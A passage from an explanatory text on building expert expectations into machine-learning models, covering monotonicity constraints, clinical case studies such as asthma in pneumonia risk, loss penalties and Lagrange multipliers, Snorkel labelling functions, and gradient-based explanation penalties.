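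This calculation assumes that there is a right answer and that people's errors are independent. If 60% of people want a model to give moral advice and 40% do not, asking 10,000 more people will measure the split more precisely but won't remove it. A developer can tell this kind of split from careless answering by asking the same people again. People who guessed will often change their answers, while people with firm views will repeat them, and those who agree on one prompt will tend to agree on related ones. This evidence is lost if the developer keeps only pooled percentages, which don't show who gave which answer.

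The right response also depends on why people disagree. If the doctors disagreed because they lacked a patient's age or symptoms, the model could ask the user for them. If people want different tones or different amounts of advice, the developer could offer a choice, and OpenAI has raised the possibility of several defaults that reflect different values. Neither approach helps when one person's preferred reply would harm someone else, as with the manager who wants to avoid hiring women. The developer then has to decide whose preference to follow, and averaging the ratings does little to justify that decision.

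Keeping every opinion also has drawbacks. No reply could meet all the criteria in CoVal's full version, and some of those criteria are confused or prejudiced. A developer who trains on them must still choose how to weight them, and can hide a decision in the weights as easily as in an average. It is safer to store each person's answers separately and combine them only at the last step, by a published rule. Hitzig and colleagues released the full set of ratings partly so that other researchers could try different rules on the same answers and see which replies rank highest.

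## Constraining the direction and shape of predictions

Many of the expectations people have of a model are about whether its prediction should rise or fall as an input changes. Doctors expect the chance of survival to fall as a cancer advances, and most people expect paying bills on time to help a loan application. These expectations are much easier to express mathematically than a rule about how a chatbot should discuss politics, and engineers can build models that always satisfy them.

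The mathematical name for this property is monotonicity. Let z be the input in question and x all the others. A model f is monotonically increasing in z if

f(x, z + δ) ≥ f(x, z) for every x, every z and every δ > 0,

and monotonically decreasing if the inequality runs the other way. The definition compares two cases that differ only in z. It allows the prediction to stay level and leaves open how steeply it rises. Even so, it can narrow the choice of model a good deal, as it did in the earlier two-feature model.

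### Monotonic trees and networks

A decision tree sorts cases into groups by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient is over 65, and gives every case in a group the same value. Gradient boosting builds many small trees in sequence, fits each one to the errors that the earlier ones left, and adds up their values. XGBoost, a popular program for gradient boosting, considers many possible questions at each step and picks the one that most reduces the training error.

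To make predicted survival fall as cancer stage increases, the program also rejects any proposed split on stage that would give the later-stage side the higher value. This check is not enough, because further splits on other features can reverse the order. Suppose a split gives early-stage patients +0.10 and late-stage patients −0.20. The program then divides the early-stage group by age, with +0.15 for younger patients and −0.10 for older ones. It divides the late-stage group by a blood marker, with 0.00 for low readings and −0.30 for high ones. An older patient with a low reading now goes from −0.10 to 0.00 as the cancer advances, so predicted survival rises.

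XGBoost prevents this by using the midpoint of the first two values, here −0.05, as a limit. Every later value must be at least −0.05 on the early-stage side and at most −0.05 on the late-stage side. The program therefore changes both −0.10 and 0.00 to −0.05, and the older patient's prediction stays level as stage increases. Since no tree's value can rise with stage, the sum of the trees' values can't either. This hard constraint holds even for patients unlike any in the training data.

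The limit is stricter than necessary. If the program had divided both groups by age and found the same four values, older patients would have gone from −0.10 to −0.30 and younger ones from +0.15 to 0.00. Both changes are in the right direction, but the program would still have altered two of the values.

A neural network is monotonically increasing in z if every weight on the paths from z to the output is zero or positive and no unit's output falls as its input rises. With the most common type of unit, however, such a network can only produce curves that never get less steep as z rises, so researchers have designed more flexible versions.

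### The prostate cancer study

*On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (Vallon, Overman and colleagues, 2025) examines how such constraints affect a realistic medical model. The study used the records of 85,432 prostate cancer patients in the United States who were diagnosed in 2004 or 2005 and had surgery or radiation therapy. The model used 23 features to predict whether a patient would be alive ten years after treatment, and 74.9% of the patients were.

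Five clinicians answered a survey about how a rise in each feature would affect survival if the others stayed the same. The researchers kept the features for which most of the clinicians expected a consistent direction, and discussed them with their main clinical collaborator. Nine features remained, all of which should lower survival as they rise: age, a score for other illnesses, the blood level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), two grades for how abnormal the cancer cells look, and four measures of the cancer's stage.

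The survey asked clinicians to assume that other features stay the same, which is hard to imagine for some of these features. Doctors assign the overall stage largely from the other three measures of stage, so they rarely see one of the four rise far on its own. The clinicians may have been thinking of all four rising together, like the expert who had only seen the earlier model's two features rise together.

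Vallon and colleagues trained XGBoost models with and without the nine constraints. With all 68,345 training patients, both models had an AUC of 0.77 on the test patients. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But in the unconstrained model, average predicted survival went up and down as PSA or tumour stage rose, even in ranges with plenty of patients. The constraints removed these irregularities.

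The researchers then repeated the comparison with 18 smaller training sizes, from 100 to 8,000 patients, and drew 300 random training sets of each size. The constraints improved performance only at 100 and 200 patients, where the data alone provide little information. At larger sizes the two kinds of model performed about equally well.

Vallon and colleagues measured the average gap between the models' predicted probabilities, how often the models ranked two patients differently, and how far they differed in the influence they gave each feature. With more data, all three distances shrank at first and then levelled off above zero. The size of the remaining gap is hard to interpret because the researchers did not report how much two unconstrained models trained on different samples would differ. The irregular curves from 68,345 patients are clearer evidence that a large data set does not produce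 the expected shape by itself.

Underspecification could explain this, since models with equal AUC can have different shapes. Overman, Vallon and Bayati (2024) give another possible reason in *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control*. Suppose the recorded outcome is g(x) + h(x) plus random noise, where g has the shape that experts expect and h is a systematic error, perhaps from incomplete records at certain hospitals. A model too simple to represent h learns only g. A larger model learns g + h, and more data only make its estimate of that sum more precise. Overman et al. prove this for a simplified type of neural network. In a simulation where the error affected only some of the training examples, a network with 5 hidden units learned a rising curve, but one with 5,000 did not.

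To test whether the pipeline was so underspecified that any constraints would have been harmless, Vallon and colleagues forced all nine features to raise predicted survival instead. Performance was significantly worse than without constraints at every training size. This result supports the clinicians on the general direction of the effects, but the test is crude, because a model that cannot treat old age as a risk will predict deaths badly even if the clinicians were wrong about one of the weaker features.

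### Whether clinicians can recognise the constrained model

Developers train language models on people's choices between two replies. Vallon and colleagues wanted to know whether clinicians could guide a risk model in the same way, which would require clinicians to recognize which of two predictions comes from the better model. Six clinicians reviewed 36 patients each, 216 in total. For each patient, they saw one bar chart from a constrained model and one from an unconstrained model. Each chart showed the five features that most influenced the prediction and whether each raised or lowered it. The clinicians chose the chart that they thought showed the better prediction, without knowing how the models differed. All the models were trained on 400 patients, because with that much data constrained and unconstrained models perform similarly but behave differently.

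The log odds of choosing the constrained model rose by 0.2947 for each unit of distance between the two models' feature influences (p = 0.031), which multiplied the odds by about 1.34. A clinician with a 40% chance of choosing the constrained model would have a 47% chance if the distance were one unit greater. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval for the multiplier from about 1.03 to 1.76.

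The clinicians chose the constrained model 47.7% of the time (95% interval 41.2% to 54.2%), which is consistent with chance, so this slope does not mean that they preferred it overall. If they tended to favour it when the models differed greatly, they must have tended to favour the other model when the difference was small. They were also no more confident when they chose the constrained model.

The charts may partly explain this, because a bar can show that a patient's age of 76 lowers the prediction, but monotonicity concerns how the prediction would change if the patient were 77. The clinicians could state the general rule in a survey much more easily than they could detect a violation in one patient's chart. The experiment is weak support for training risk models on such choices, especially because only one clinician saw each patient.

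### Asthma and pneumonia

In a well-known case from the 1990s, researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could decide whom to admit. A neural network was the most accurate. A simpler model made of readable rules, trained on the same data, learned that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying. Doctors found this pattern alarming, although it was probably true.

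The doctors on the project considered asthma a serious risk factor, but according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, they thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals had most likely admitted patients with asthma immediately, often to intensive care. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner.

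Suppose that 10% of patients without asthma die, that 20% of patients with asthma would die under ordinary care, and that immediate intensive care lowers this to 5%. Patients with asthma then have a 5% death rate in the data, so an accurate model will predict 5%. Held-out data will confirm the prediction because those patients received the same intensive care. If a hospital sends patients with asthma home because of this prediction, their risk of death rises to 20% or more.

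The model correctly predicts how many patients die under existing care, but the hospital needs to know how many would die without it. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that such a model is fine for a health insurer but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatment.

A monotonicity constraint could stop the model from treating asthma as protective. Because asthma is associated with lower risk in the data, the best fit within the constraint would give it roughly no effect. In the invented example, the prediction for patients with asthma would rise from 5% to about 10%, which is safer but still half the true risk under ordinary care. The constraint cannot correct the remaining 10-point underestimate, because the data contain no patients with asthma who received ordinary care.

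Someone also has to think of the constraint in advance. The neural network had probably learned the asthma pattern too, but nobody could see it in the network, which might also have contained similar patterns that the rules had missed. The researchers therefore chose a less accurate model that people could understand. In later work with readable models, Caruana found that chest pain, heart disease and an obstructed airway also appeared to lower the risk.

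### Editing a model by hand

Caruana, Koch and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, stress that in critical applications people need to understand, validate and edit what a model has learned. A generalised additive model, or GAM, makes this possible. Its prediction is a sum of separate curves,

score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ),

so a doctor can look at the curve for age, say, and change it without affecting the others. If engineers instead deleted asthma from the data and trained again, a related feature such as an obstructed airway might take over part of its effect.

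*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a program that lets experts reshape these curves on a screen. The researchers worked with a physician to repair a GAM trained on data from 14,199 pneumonia patients. They removed the effect of asthma. They also found that predicted risk dropped sharply after age 100, to about the level of someone 30 years younger. A few very robust centenarians might explain the drop, but the physicians did not want to deny care to very old patients on so little evidence. The researchers therefore gave patients over 100 the same risk score as slightly younger ones.

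This last edit lowered accuracy by 0.0004, or two patients in the sample of 5,000 loaded into the program. Such a small drop is weak evidence that the edit was right, because only 28 patients in the sample were old enough to be affected. Even if the edit had been wrong for all of them, overall accuracy would have fallen by at most 0.0056. The program also showed that these patients were disproportionately women, which overall accuracy alone would not reveal.

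Experts can also apply monotonicity to part of a curve. GAM Changer does this with isotonic regression, which finds the closest curve that never falls. If four neighbouring groups of equal size have scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6, it averages the two that are out of order and returns 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. The average is weighted by group size, so if the second group had three times as many patients as the third, both would get 0.45.

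A physician used this tool on a model that predicted which children needed treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Above a normal breathing rate, the risk should never fall as a child breathes faster. Isotonic regression removed the dips in predicted risk and kept most of a level stretch at moderately raised rates, which are common in children with bronchiolitis or asthma who don't have sepsis. A straight line would also have removed the dips, but it would have erased the level stretch.

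Some edits depend on which mistakes people consider worse. The same physician raised the predicted risk at very low blood pressures because missing a case of sepsis is worse than a false alarm, even though many of those readings were probably errors. Wang and colleagues would make different choices for prostate cancer screening, where they consider false alarms the greater danger.

Seven data scientists who tried the program on a loan model disagreed about when to edit it. The model predicted that applicants with very little debt were less likely to repay than those with somewhat more. Five thought this made sense, because people without debts may have little experience of borrowing. Two of those five raised the score anyway, one to avoid punishing people for having no debt. Another wanted to consult finance experts first. All seven enjoyed using the program, but the study did not test whether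 edited models lead to better decisions.

### Ethical requirements

As with the applicant who has no debt, people may want predictions to move in a certain direction even if they doubt that the data support it. *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints* (Wang and Gupta, 2020) uses monotonicity to impose ethical rules of this kind. Deontological ethics judges conduct by rules rather than by results. Two of the paper's rules are that a model should not penalise people for good attributes and that it should favour the less fortunate if there are no other relevant differences.

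One neural network used 19,064 students' undergraduate grades and scores on the LSAT, the law school admission test, to predict whether they would pass the bar exam. For students with an LSAT score of 15, its output was higher for a grade average of 2.7 than for one of 3.5. An admissions office that used the network would have rejected some students it would have accepted with lower grades.

Wang and Gupta then trained a GAM whose two curves could never fall. After each training step, the program moved the curves back to the nearest curves that met this constraint. Test accuracy was 94.97%, compared with 94.89% for the same model without constraints. This comparison could barely have revealed any harm from the constraint, because 94.86% of the students passed and a model that predicted success for everyone would have done almost as well.

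In a test on predicting which credit card users would default, the rule was that paying a bill earlier must never hurt someone's score. An unconstrained model broke this rule by rating people who were five or six months late as safer than people who were two or three months late, because it had few examples of long delays. With all 24 features, six constraints lowered test accuracy from 82.02% to 80.86%, or about 70 more errors among the 6,000 people in the test set. Wang and Gupta attribute this to chance, since accuracy on the training data hardly changed. Repeating the test on other random splits of the data would show whether they are right. If the loss is real, it is evidence against the belief that late payers are riskier, but a lender could still accept it for the sake of a fair rule.

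Their third data set contained 619,327 requests for school funding. The constraints ensured that, all else being equal, a request never scored lower because the school was poorer or the project reached more students. Using all 28 features, the model had an AUC of 0.746 with or without the constraints.

A rule that poverty never lowers an individual's score does not guarantee that a poorer group's average score will be at least as high as a less poor group's. Suppose, in a simplified version of Wang and Gupta's counterexample, that applicants who passed an exam score 1.5 and everyone else scores 0, regardless of poverty. This satisfies the rule, but if 90% of a moderately poor group passed and only 10% of a poorer group did, the average scores are 1.35 and 0.15. Wang and Gupta prove that if no combination of the other features is more than C times as common in the first group as in the second,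 the first group's average is at most C times the second's. In this example C is 0.9/0.1 = 9, and the averages differ by exactly that factor, so the limit can be too loose to be of much use.

The constraint also protects people only through the features that someone thought to constrain. Unconstrained features may contain much of the same information, as a postcode does about income. Photographs and voice recordings have no natural order, so the method does not apply to them directly.

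### Adjusting a model without retraining

A hospital that buys a risk model may be unable to retrain it or see inside it. Overman and colleagues propose a way to adjust such a model from outside. They replace each prediction f(x) with an interval,

[f(x) − λ⁻, f(x) + λ⁺],

and widen the intervals until they usually leave room for predictions that move in the right direction.

To choose the width, they use a calibration set, a sample of cases that the model did not see in training. Suppose predictions should fall as a feature rises. For each case, the program replaces the value of that feature with another drawn at random from the data, and asks the model for a second prediction. If the prediction for the higher value exceeds the other by more than λ⁻ + λ⁺, the two intervals don't overlap, and no values inside them could obey the rule. The program counts this as a failure. A method called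 conformal risk control then selects the narrowest intervals for which

(failures + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where n is the number of calibration cases and α is the failure rate that the user will tolerate. With 99 cases and an α of 0.1, the intervals may fail nine times. Adding 1 to the failures assumes the worst about the next case. If that case comes from the same source as the calibration set, its chance of failure is then at most α, averaged over possible calibration sets.

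This guarantee covers one random comparison at a time. Overman and colleagues also claim a limit on the chance that the intervals are far from containing any function that falls throughout. For monotonicity, the limit depends on random comparisons detecting such intervals often enough, which they don't always do. For example, a feature might have 100 equally common values, with predictions of 99, 100, 97, 98 and so on down to 1, 2. Any function that falls throughout must differ from this model on at least half of the values. Overman and colleagues' calculation implies that a random comparison should detect a model this far off nearly 25% of the time, but it finds one of the misplaced pairs only 1% of the time. With an α of 0.05 and enough calibration cases, the procedure would leave the model unchanged. Such small reversals are often harmless, but they resemble the dips that the physician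 removed from the sepsis model.

The experiments compared the adjusted model with an XGBoost model that had the constraint from the start. The table gives the mean squared error on test data.

| Requirement | Original | Adjusted, α = 0.1 | Adjusted, α = 0.01 | Constrained in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A power plant's output falls with exhaust vacuum | 10.19 | 10.47 | 14.46 | 16.21 |
| An abalone's age rises with shell weight | 5.41 | 5.46 | 6.67 | 5.45 |
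| Concrete's strength rises with cement content | 24.15 | 24.18 | 25.45 | 22.44 |

For the power plant, the adjusted model seems to do better than the constrained one, but only the constrained model prevents predictions from moving in the wrong direction. The adjusted model's single predictions, which the researchers had to derive from its intervals to calculate an error, can still do so. The original model also broke the rule in 75% of comparisons, and imposing the rule in training raised the error by more than half. The power plant data may be biased, or the expected relation may not hold once temperature and the other features stay fixed.

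On the concrete data, the constrained model had the lowest error, perhaps partly because it also trained on the calibration cases. On the abalone data, it met the requirement fully with almost no increase in error, while the adjusted model at an α of 0.01 had a considerably higher error. An engineer who can retrain a model therefore has good reason to build the constraint into it and use the adjustment only for models that nobody can change.

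## Penalties, labelling rules and corrected explanations

An engineer can build monotonicity into a model because it is easy to specify which functions are monotonic. Few other expectations are as easy to specify. *Perspectives on Incorporating Expert Feedback into Model Updates* (Chen, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) points out that an engineer can also act on an expert's remark by changing the training examples or the training loss. These options remain available when nobody knows how to build the expectation into the model's structure.

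### Adding a penalty to the training loss

The usual change to the loss is an extra term:

total loss = training loss + λ · violation.

The violation is zero when the model behaves as expected and grows as the model departs from that behaviour. The number λ sets how much training accuracy the engineer will give up to reduce the violation.

In the two-feature model, where x1 and x2 are always equal in the training data, even a tiny penalty λ·w2² makes (1, 0) the best solution without reducing accuracy. However, training can be slow to reach it. If the inputs have variance 1, λ is 0.001 and the step size is 0.1, gradient descent takes about 6,900 steps to halve w2. If an engineer stops training early, the model may still use x2.

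In the version with surgical ink, x2 equals the target and x1 is a noisy copy of it, so the training loss is (1 − w1 − w2)² + w1². Adding λ·w2² and minimising gives

w1 = λ/(1 + 2λ), w2 = 1/(1 + 2λ), mean squared error = 2λ²/(1 + 2λ)².

As λ goes from 0.1 to 1 to 10, w2 falls from 0.83 to 0.33 to 0.05, and the error rises from 0.01 to 0.22 to 0.45.

An engineer can therefore look for the source of the problem by raising λ and watching the training error. The error stays the same if the pipeline is underspecified. It rises if the failure is structural, but also if the expert is wrong about x2.

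### Lagrange multipliers

A penalty does not say how much violation is acceptable. Constrained optimisation does, by minimising the training loss subject to violation ≤ ε. One way to solve this problem is to keep the penalty but let λ, now called a Lagrange multiplier, change during training:

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (violation − ε)),

where η is a step size. While the model exceeds the limit, λ rises and pushes harder. Once the model is within the limit, λ falls again.

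Suppose the limit is w2² ≤ 0.01, so that w2 can be at most 0.1. With the ink data, the constrained solution has λ = 4.5 and an error of 0.405. With the original data, it has λ = 0, because the limit does not raise the error. The final λ is the rate at which the error falls as the expectation is relaxed. In the ink example, relaxing the limit on w2² from 0.010 to 0.011 would lower the error by about 4.5 × 0.001.

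Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that fixed penalties are often the wrong default when a requirement must be met. One reason is that the right penalty weight, λ, may not exist. Their example is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below some limit, say 0.5. The answer is x = π/6, where cos x is about 0.87. Training with a fixed penalty instead minimises cos x + λ·sin x, which is always lowest at an end of the range. If λ is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin x is 1 and exceeds the limit. If λ is above 1, the minimum is at 0, which satisfies the limit but gives the largest possible cos x. This cannot happen when the loss and the constraint are convex, or bowl-shaped, but those of neural networks rarely are.

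Even when a suitable λ exists, finding it may take many training runs. In one test, a classifier's average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. Ramirez and colleagues tried 20 values of λ across six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of the target. The closest met the requirement with an accuracy of 74%. When they used the same 20 values as the step size η for a Lagrange multiplier, 15 hit the target, with an accuracy of 84%. Each run took about 5% longer. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a good fixed λ, so the experiment mainly shows that multipliers are easier to tune.

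They also object that a fixed penalty makes it easy to weaken a requirement without anyone noticing. Raising a stated limit on unfairness from 0% to 3% is a visible decision, but lowering the penalty's weight λ from 10 to 5 can look like routine tuning even if it has the same effect.

Multipliers can oscillate, and on the cosine example the simple update above never converges. Ramirez and colleagues had to damp it, which adds another setting to tune, though two of them proved in a 2026 paper that enough damping makes the method converge from nearby starting points. A model can also meet a limit on the training data and exceed it on new data. This can happen with the 70% requirement, which depends on who is in the data, but not with w2 = 0, which depends only on the model.

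They recommend penalties for preferences and constraints for requirements. A penalty also suits a belief, because minimising mean squared error plus λ·w2² gives the most probable weights under a normal prior centred on w2 = 0. If the errors have variance σ² and the prior has variance τ², the matching λ for n training examples is σ²/(nτ²). This λ shrinks as n grows, which suits an analyst who thinks neighbourhood has no effect on repayment but would accept evidence that it does. A regulator who forbids the use of neighbourhood wants a limit that stays the same as n grows.

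### Stating how often a label should occur

Experts may know how common a label is without knowing which examples have it. The head of a customer service department might say that about 65% of messages containing the word "refund" are complaints. Generalized expectation criteria turn this estimate into a penalty. The program averages the model's predicted probability of a complaint over unlabelled messages that contain the word, and penalises the difference between that average and 65%, usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

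Posterior regularisation uses the same statement in two alternating steps. The program first finds the smallest change to the model's current predictions, again measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, that brings their average to 65%. It then trains the model towards the changed predictions. Suppose the model gives half of the messages a 50% chance of being complaints and the other half a 20% chance, for an average of 35%. The smallest change multiplies the odds for every message by the same factor, here 4. Odds of 1 to 1 become 4 to 1, or 80%, and odds of 1 to 4 become 1 to 1, or 50%. The new average is 65%, and the first half of the messages still have a higher predicted chance of being complaints than the second.

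In both methods, the expert's statement constrains only an average. A model that predicts 65% for every message satisfies it, and so does one that is certain about every message but gives the label to the wrong 65%. Choosing between such models requires other training data or further statements from the expert. The stated frequency can also go out of date, for example when a faulty product causes a surge in complaints.

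### Labelling functions

Experts can also say which label a case should get when it shows a certain sign. Snorkel, a system from Stanford University, lets them write these rules as short programs called labelling functions. One task in *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) is to find sentences in medical papers which state that a chemical causes a disease. One function checks whether the word "causes" appears between the two names. If the word is there, the function returns "true" when the chemical comes first and "false" when the disease does. Otherwise it abstains.

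Such rules are often wrong and often conflict, so Snorkel estimates how accurate each one is, without any correct labels, from how often they agree. A simplified case shows why this is possible. Suppose three functions never abstain, make independent errors, and are right more often than not. If two of them have accuracies a and b, they agree with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), and so

2 · (agreement rate) − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1).

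Suppose the first and second functions agree on 74% of cases, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. The left-hand sides are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. For the first function, (2a − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, which gives an accuracy of 90%. The same calculation gives 80% for the second and 70% for the third. If the first function answers "true" and the other two answer "false", a majority vote returns "false". Weighting the answers by accuracy gives a 49% chance of "true" if both labels are equally common. Snorkel uses such probabilities as training labels.

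The calculation goes badly wrong when errors are not independent. If the third function is a copy of the second, the two always agree, and the formula estimates their accuracy as 100% instead of 80%, and the first function's as 74% instead of 90%. Counting two doctors who learned from the same patients as separate evidence is the same error. Snorkel therefore also looks for functions whose answers are too closely related, and corrects for them.

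In the last step, an ordinary neural network trains on the probabilistic labels and can pick up signs that no rule mentions. Ratner and colleagues measured success by F1, which combines the share of reported relations that are correct with the share of correct relations that the system reports. On the chemical task, the network scored 45.3, compared with 47.3 when trained on hand-labelled data and 29.4 when trained on labels from an existing database. On a task of finding married couples in news articles, the network scored 54.2 with either Snorkel's labels or hand labels. The labelling functions scored 57.4 on that task without the network, so the last step does not always help.

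Snorkel's developers also held a workshop for researchers with little or no experience of the system. In about seven hours, including two and a half for writing functions, 14 participants reached an average F1 of 30.4 on the couples task. Seven hours of hand labelling by crowd workers would have given 20.9. Individual scores ranged from 12.0 to 48.7, so the method depends a lot on who writes the rules. Pooling all 125 functions and correcting for related ones raised the score to 56.6. These are the developers' own results, on tasks where a few telltale phrases help a lot. Most photographs contain nothing as easy to write a rule about as the word "causes". For lung X-rays, the team wrote functions to label the radiologists' reports, then used those labels to train a classifier on the images.

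### Decision rules from experts

People may find it easier to state a rule when they can see a mistake. Nikitin and Kaski (2021), in *Decision Rule Elicitation for Domain Adaptation*, had noticed that maintenance experts at a telecom company worked by rules of thumb and could explain them. In their method, a person looks at cases that a trained model got wrong and writes a rule that would have got them right. The program learns a weight for each rule and mixes the rules' combined prediction with the original model's:

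prediction = α · (original model) + (1 − α) · (rules).

Their first user study used points on a plane. In the training data, points on the left belonged to one class and points on the right to the other. The test points lay higher up, where the classes were reversed, so a model trained on the original data got every test point wrong. Adding rules from ten participants raised test accuracy to 99.8% and kept training accuracy at 99.5%. When the model learned from corrected labels instead, it got the test points right and nearly all the training points wrong.

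That comparison favours the rules because the model was a logistic regression, which can only divide the plane with one straight line. No single line fits both arrangements, whatever labels the model receives, but a rule such as "left and low, or right and high" does. A more flexible model might have learned as much from the labels. Seven participants' rules each brought test accuracy to at least 98.5%, but the other three left it at 50%, 47% and 1.5%. Two of those three participants had seen only 1% of the data before writing their rules.

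The second study was more realistic. A model trained on film reviews predicted whether reviews of other products, from groceries to software, were positive. Ten people wrote 281 rules, most of them simple checks for a phrase. Mixing in the rules beat every alternative on 4 of 25 topics, and did at least as well as corrected labels on most. But Nikitin and Kaski counted a topic as a win if the method came first for at least one value of α, and someone using it on a new topic would have to choose α without seeing the results. Still, the best values were similar across topics, at around 0.85, so it usually worked best to give the original model most of the weight.

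A rule can use only the features in the data. *LLM Enhancement with Domain Expert Mental Model to Reduce LLM Hallucination* (2025) recounts earlier studies in which researchers drew up diagnostic rules with a radiologist, based on 11 features of medical images. The rules matched his own diagnoses in 18 of 30 cases. In the other 12, he had relied on features outside the list. He was also wary of a statistically sound rule that linked cancer to the density and volume of calcium deposits, while his own version required an irregular shape as well.

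### Asking clinicians to judge a model's rules

In *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning*, Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues (2019) had a program write rules and clinicians judge them. The data covered 24,508 intensive-care patients treated at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2008, with 17 features for each patient. The program built many small decision trees, turned their branches into rules, and kept the 126 most useful for predicting death in hospital. Each rule describes a group of patients, such as those over a certain age with low blood pressure and a low coma score.

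Fifteen clinicians rated how risky it was to belong to each group compared with all patients, from 1 (much less risky) to 5 (much more). They did not see how many patients in the group had died. They took 41 minutes on average to judge all 126 rules, barely enough time to read a few dozen patient records. The researchers then ranked the rules by the clinicians' average rating and by the actual death rate. The two rankings broadly agreed, and the researchers examined the rules on which they differed most.

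One of these involved the Glasgow Coma Scale, on which unresponsive patients score low. Clinicians expected patients with very low scores to be in grave danger, but their death rate was moderate. The database recorded the lowest score for every intubated patient, since nobody could test how a patient with a breathing tube responded. Of the patients who scored below 8 and had no tube, 28% died, compared with 19% of intubated patients.

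Another problem involved a measure of blood oxygen that was missing for 54% of patients. Most patients with a measurement were intubated, but few of those without one were. Filling in the missing values with the average, 332.6, placed the patients without a measurement just below the cut-offs of about 337 and 342 in two of the rules. Clinicians judged the oxygen level by what it means for the body, but in the model it served as a proxy for intubation, which the data did not record.

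The clinicians were sometimes wrong. They overestimated the danger of being over 80 for patients who were otherwise stable, and underestimated the danger of high levels of urea nitrogen and bilirubin in the blood.

To use the ratings in training, Gennatas and colleagues penalise the weight c_k of each rule k by

λ · Σₖ (|difference in rank| / sₖ) · |c_k|,

where sₖ is the standard deviation of the clinicians' ratings. A rule loses influence when the clinicians disagree with the data, but less so when they also disagree with one another. In the main test, the researchers simply deleted the rules with the largest differences in rank.

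Deleting rules made predictions worse for held-out patients from the same database, but better for new patients treated between 2008 and 2012, and for the original patients after the database's maintainers had recoded some variables. Keeping only the 53 rules with the closest agreement removed too much. On the recoded data, models restricted to rules that the clinicians broadly agreed with reached their best performance with about 400 training patients, while models with all the rules needed about 800.

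These results are unusually direct evidence that expert judgement can help even when tests on held-out data favour ignoring it. An engineer who chose λ by testing on more patients from the original database would have set it to zero. Gennatas and colleagues therefore recommend choosing λ on data from another source, ideally another hospital, though all their own patients came from a single hospital. The penalty also applies whether or not the experts are right, so it weakens the correct rules about urea nitrogen as well as the misleading ones about coma scores. Where a disagreement reveals a coding error, correcting the variable is better than penalising every rule that uses it.

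### Right for the right reasons

Images have thousands of pixels, and a neural network has no single weight like w2 that shows how far it relies on one of them. It does have a gradient, the rate at which its output changes when one pixel changes slightly. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, used these gradients as explanations of the network's predictions, and penalised explanations that people had marked as wrong. Someone sets A_nd to 1 if feature d of example n should not matter, and to 0 otherwise. The penalty is

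λ · Σₙ Σ_d ( A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log pₖ(xₙ) )²,

where pₖ is the predicted probability of class k. In the two-feature model, the gradient of the prediction with respect to x2 is w2, so penalising its square gives back the familiar λ·w2².

Their main test used handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network got 55% of the test images right, compared with 96% for the same network on digits without squares. Penalising the gradients inside the squares closed this gap. In a simpler task with two possible rules, marking 0.2% of the training images was enough to switch the network from one rule to the other, as long as every training step included some of them.

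Choosing λ is hard here too, because validation images usually contain the same shortcut, so tuning on them favours a λ of zero. Ross and colleagues suggest raising λ until the penalty is about as large as the training loss. In their tests, setting λ ten times too high or too low made little difference, but a λ far above this level made the network's predictions no better than chance.

Later methods replaced the gradient with other measures of a feature's influence, or asked people to mark concepts instead of pixels. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, identify a weakness in methods that penalise explanations one example at a time. A gradient describes the model only in the immediate neighbourhood of an example. Suppose that x2 takes whole-number values in the training data, and that the model is

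f(x2) = x2 − sin(2πx2)/(2π).

The gradient of the model f with respect to x2 is 1 − cos(2πx2), which is zero at every whole number. Since x2 is a whole number at every training point, the penalty is zero. Yet the model depends entirely on x2, with f(0) = 0, f(1) = 1 and f(2) = 2. It changes only between the training points, where the penalty does not apply. An engineer can prevent this by forcing the model to be very smooth, but that may also stop it from learning the patterns it needs.

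Heo and colleagues instead change the irrelevant part of each training image and require the network to keep giving the right answer. The version shown below searches for the change that does the most harm. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in whichever group of images the model handled worst.

| Images | Ordinary training | Gradient penalty | Changed images | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
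| Digits beside a decoy | 10.5 | 46.2 | 51.4 | 95.8 |
| Diseased and healthy leaves | 54.8 | 68.2 | 78.5 | 76.7 |
| Skin lesions | 55.9 | 60.2 | 64.4 | 67.5 |

The decoy in this version filled half of the image, which made it much harder to ignore than a small square. Changing the images is not enough with a decoy this large, because a model can average over hundreds of irrelevant pixels and still recover the answer when some of them change. The gradient penalty alone tended to suppress the digit along with the decoy. Combining the two methods nearly solved the problem, but the researchers chose their settings using validation images in which the decoy was misleading, which someone with only the original data could not do.

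On the skin images, the methods that raised the worst group's score also caught fewer cancers. About half of the harmless lesions had a coloured patch beside them, and none of the cancers did. An ordinary network treated a missing patch as a sign of cancer, so it caught 79.6% of cancers but was right about only 55.9% of harmless lesions without a patch. With the gradient penalty, it was right about 67.1% of those harmless lesions but caught only 63.2% of cancers. With both methods, it was right about 69.6% of those harmless lesions and caught 70.4% of cancers. The ordinary network had caught some cancers because they had no patch, but a clinic would still want to know that the corrected networks miss more cancers.

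### Shortcuts that nobody has noticed

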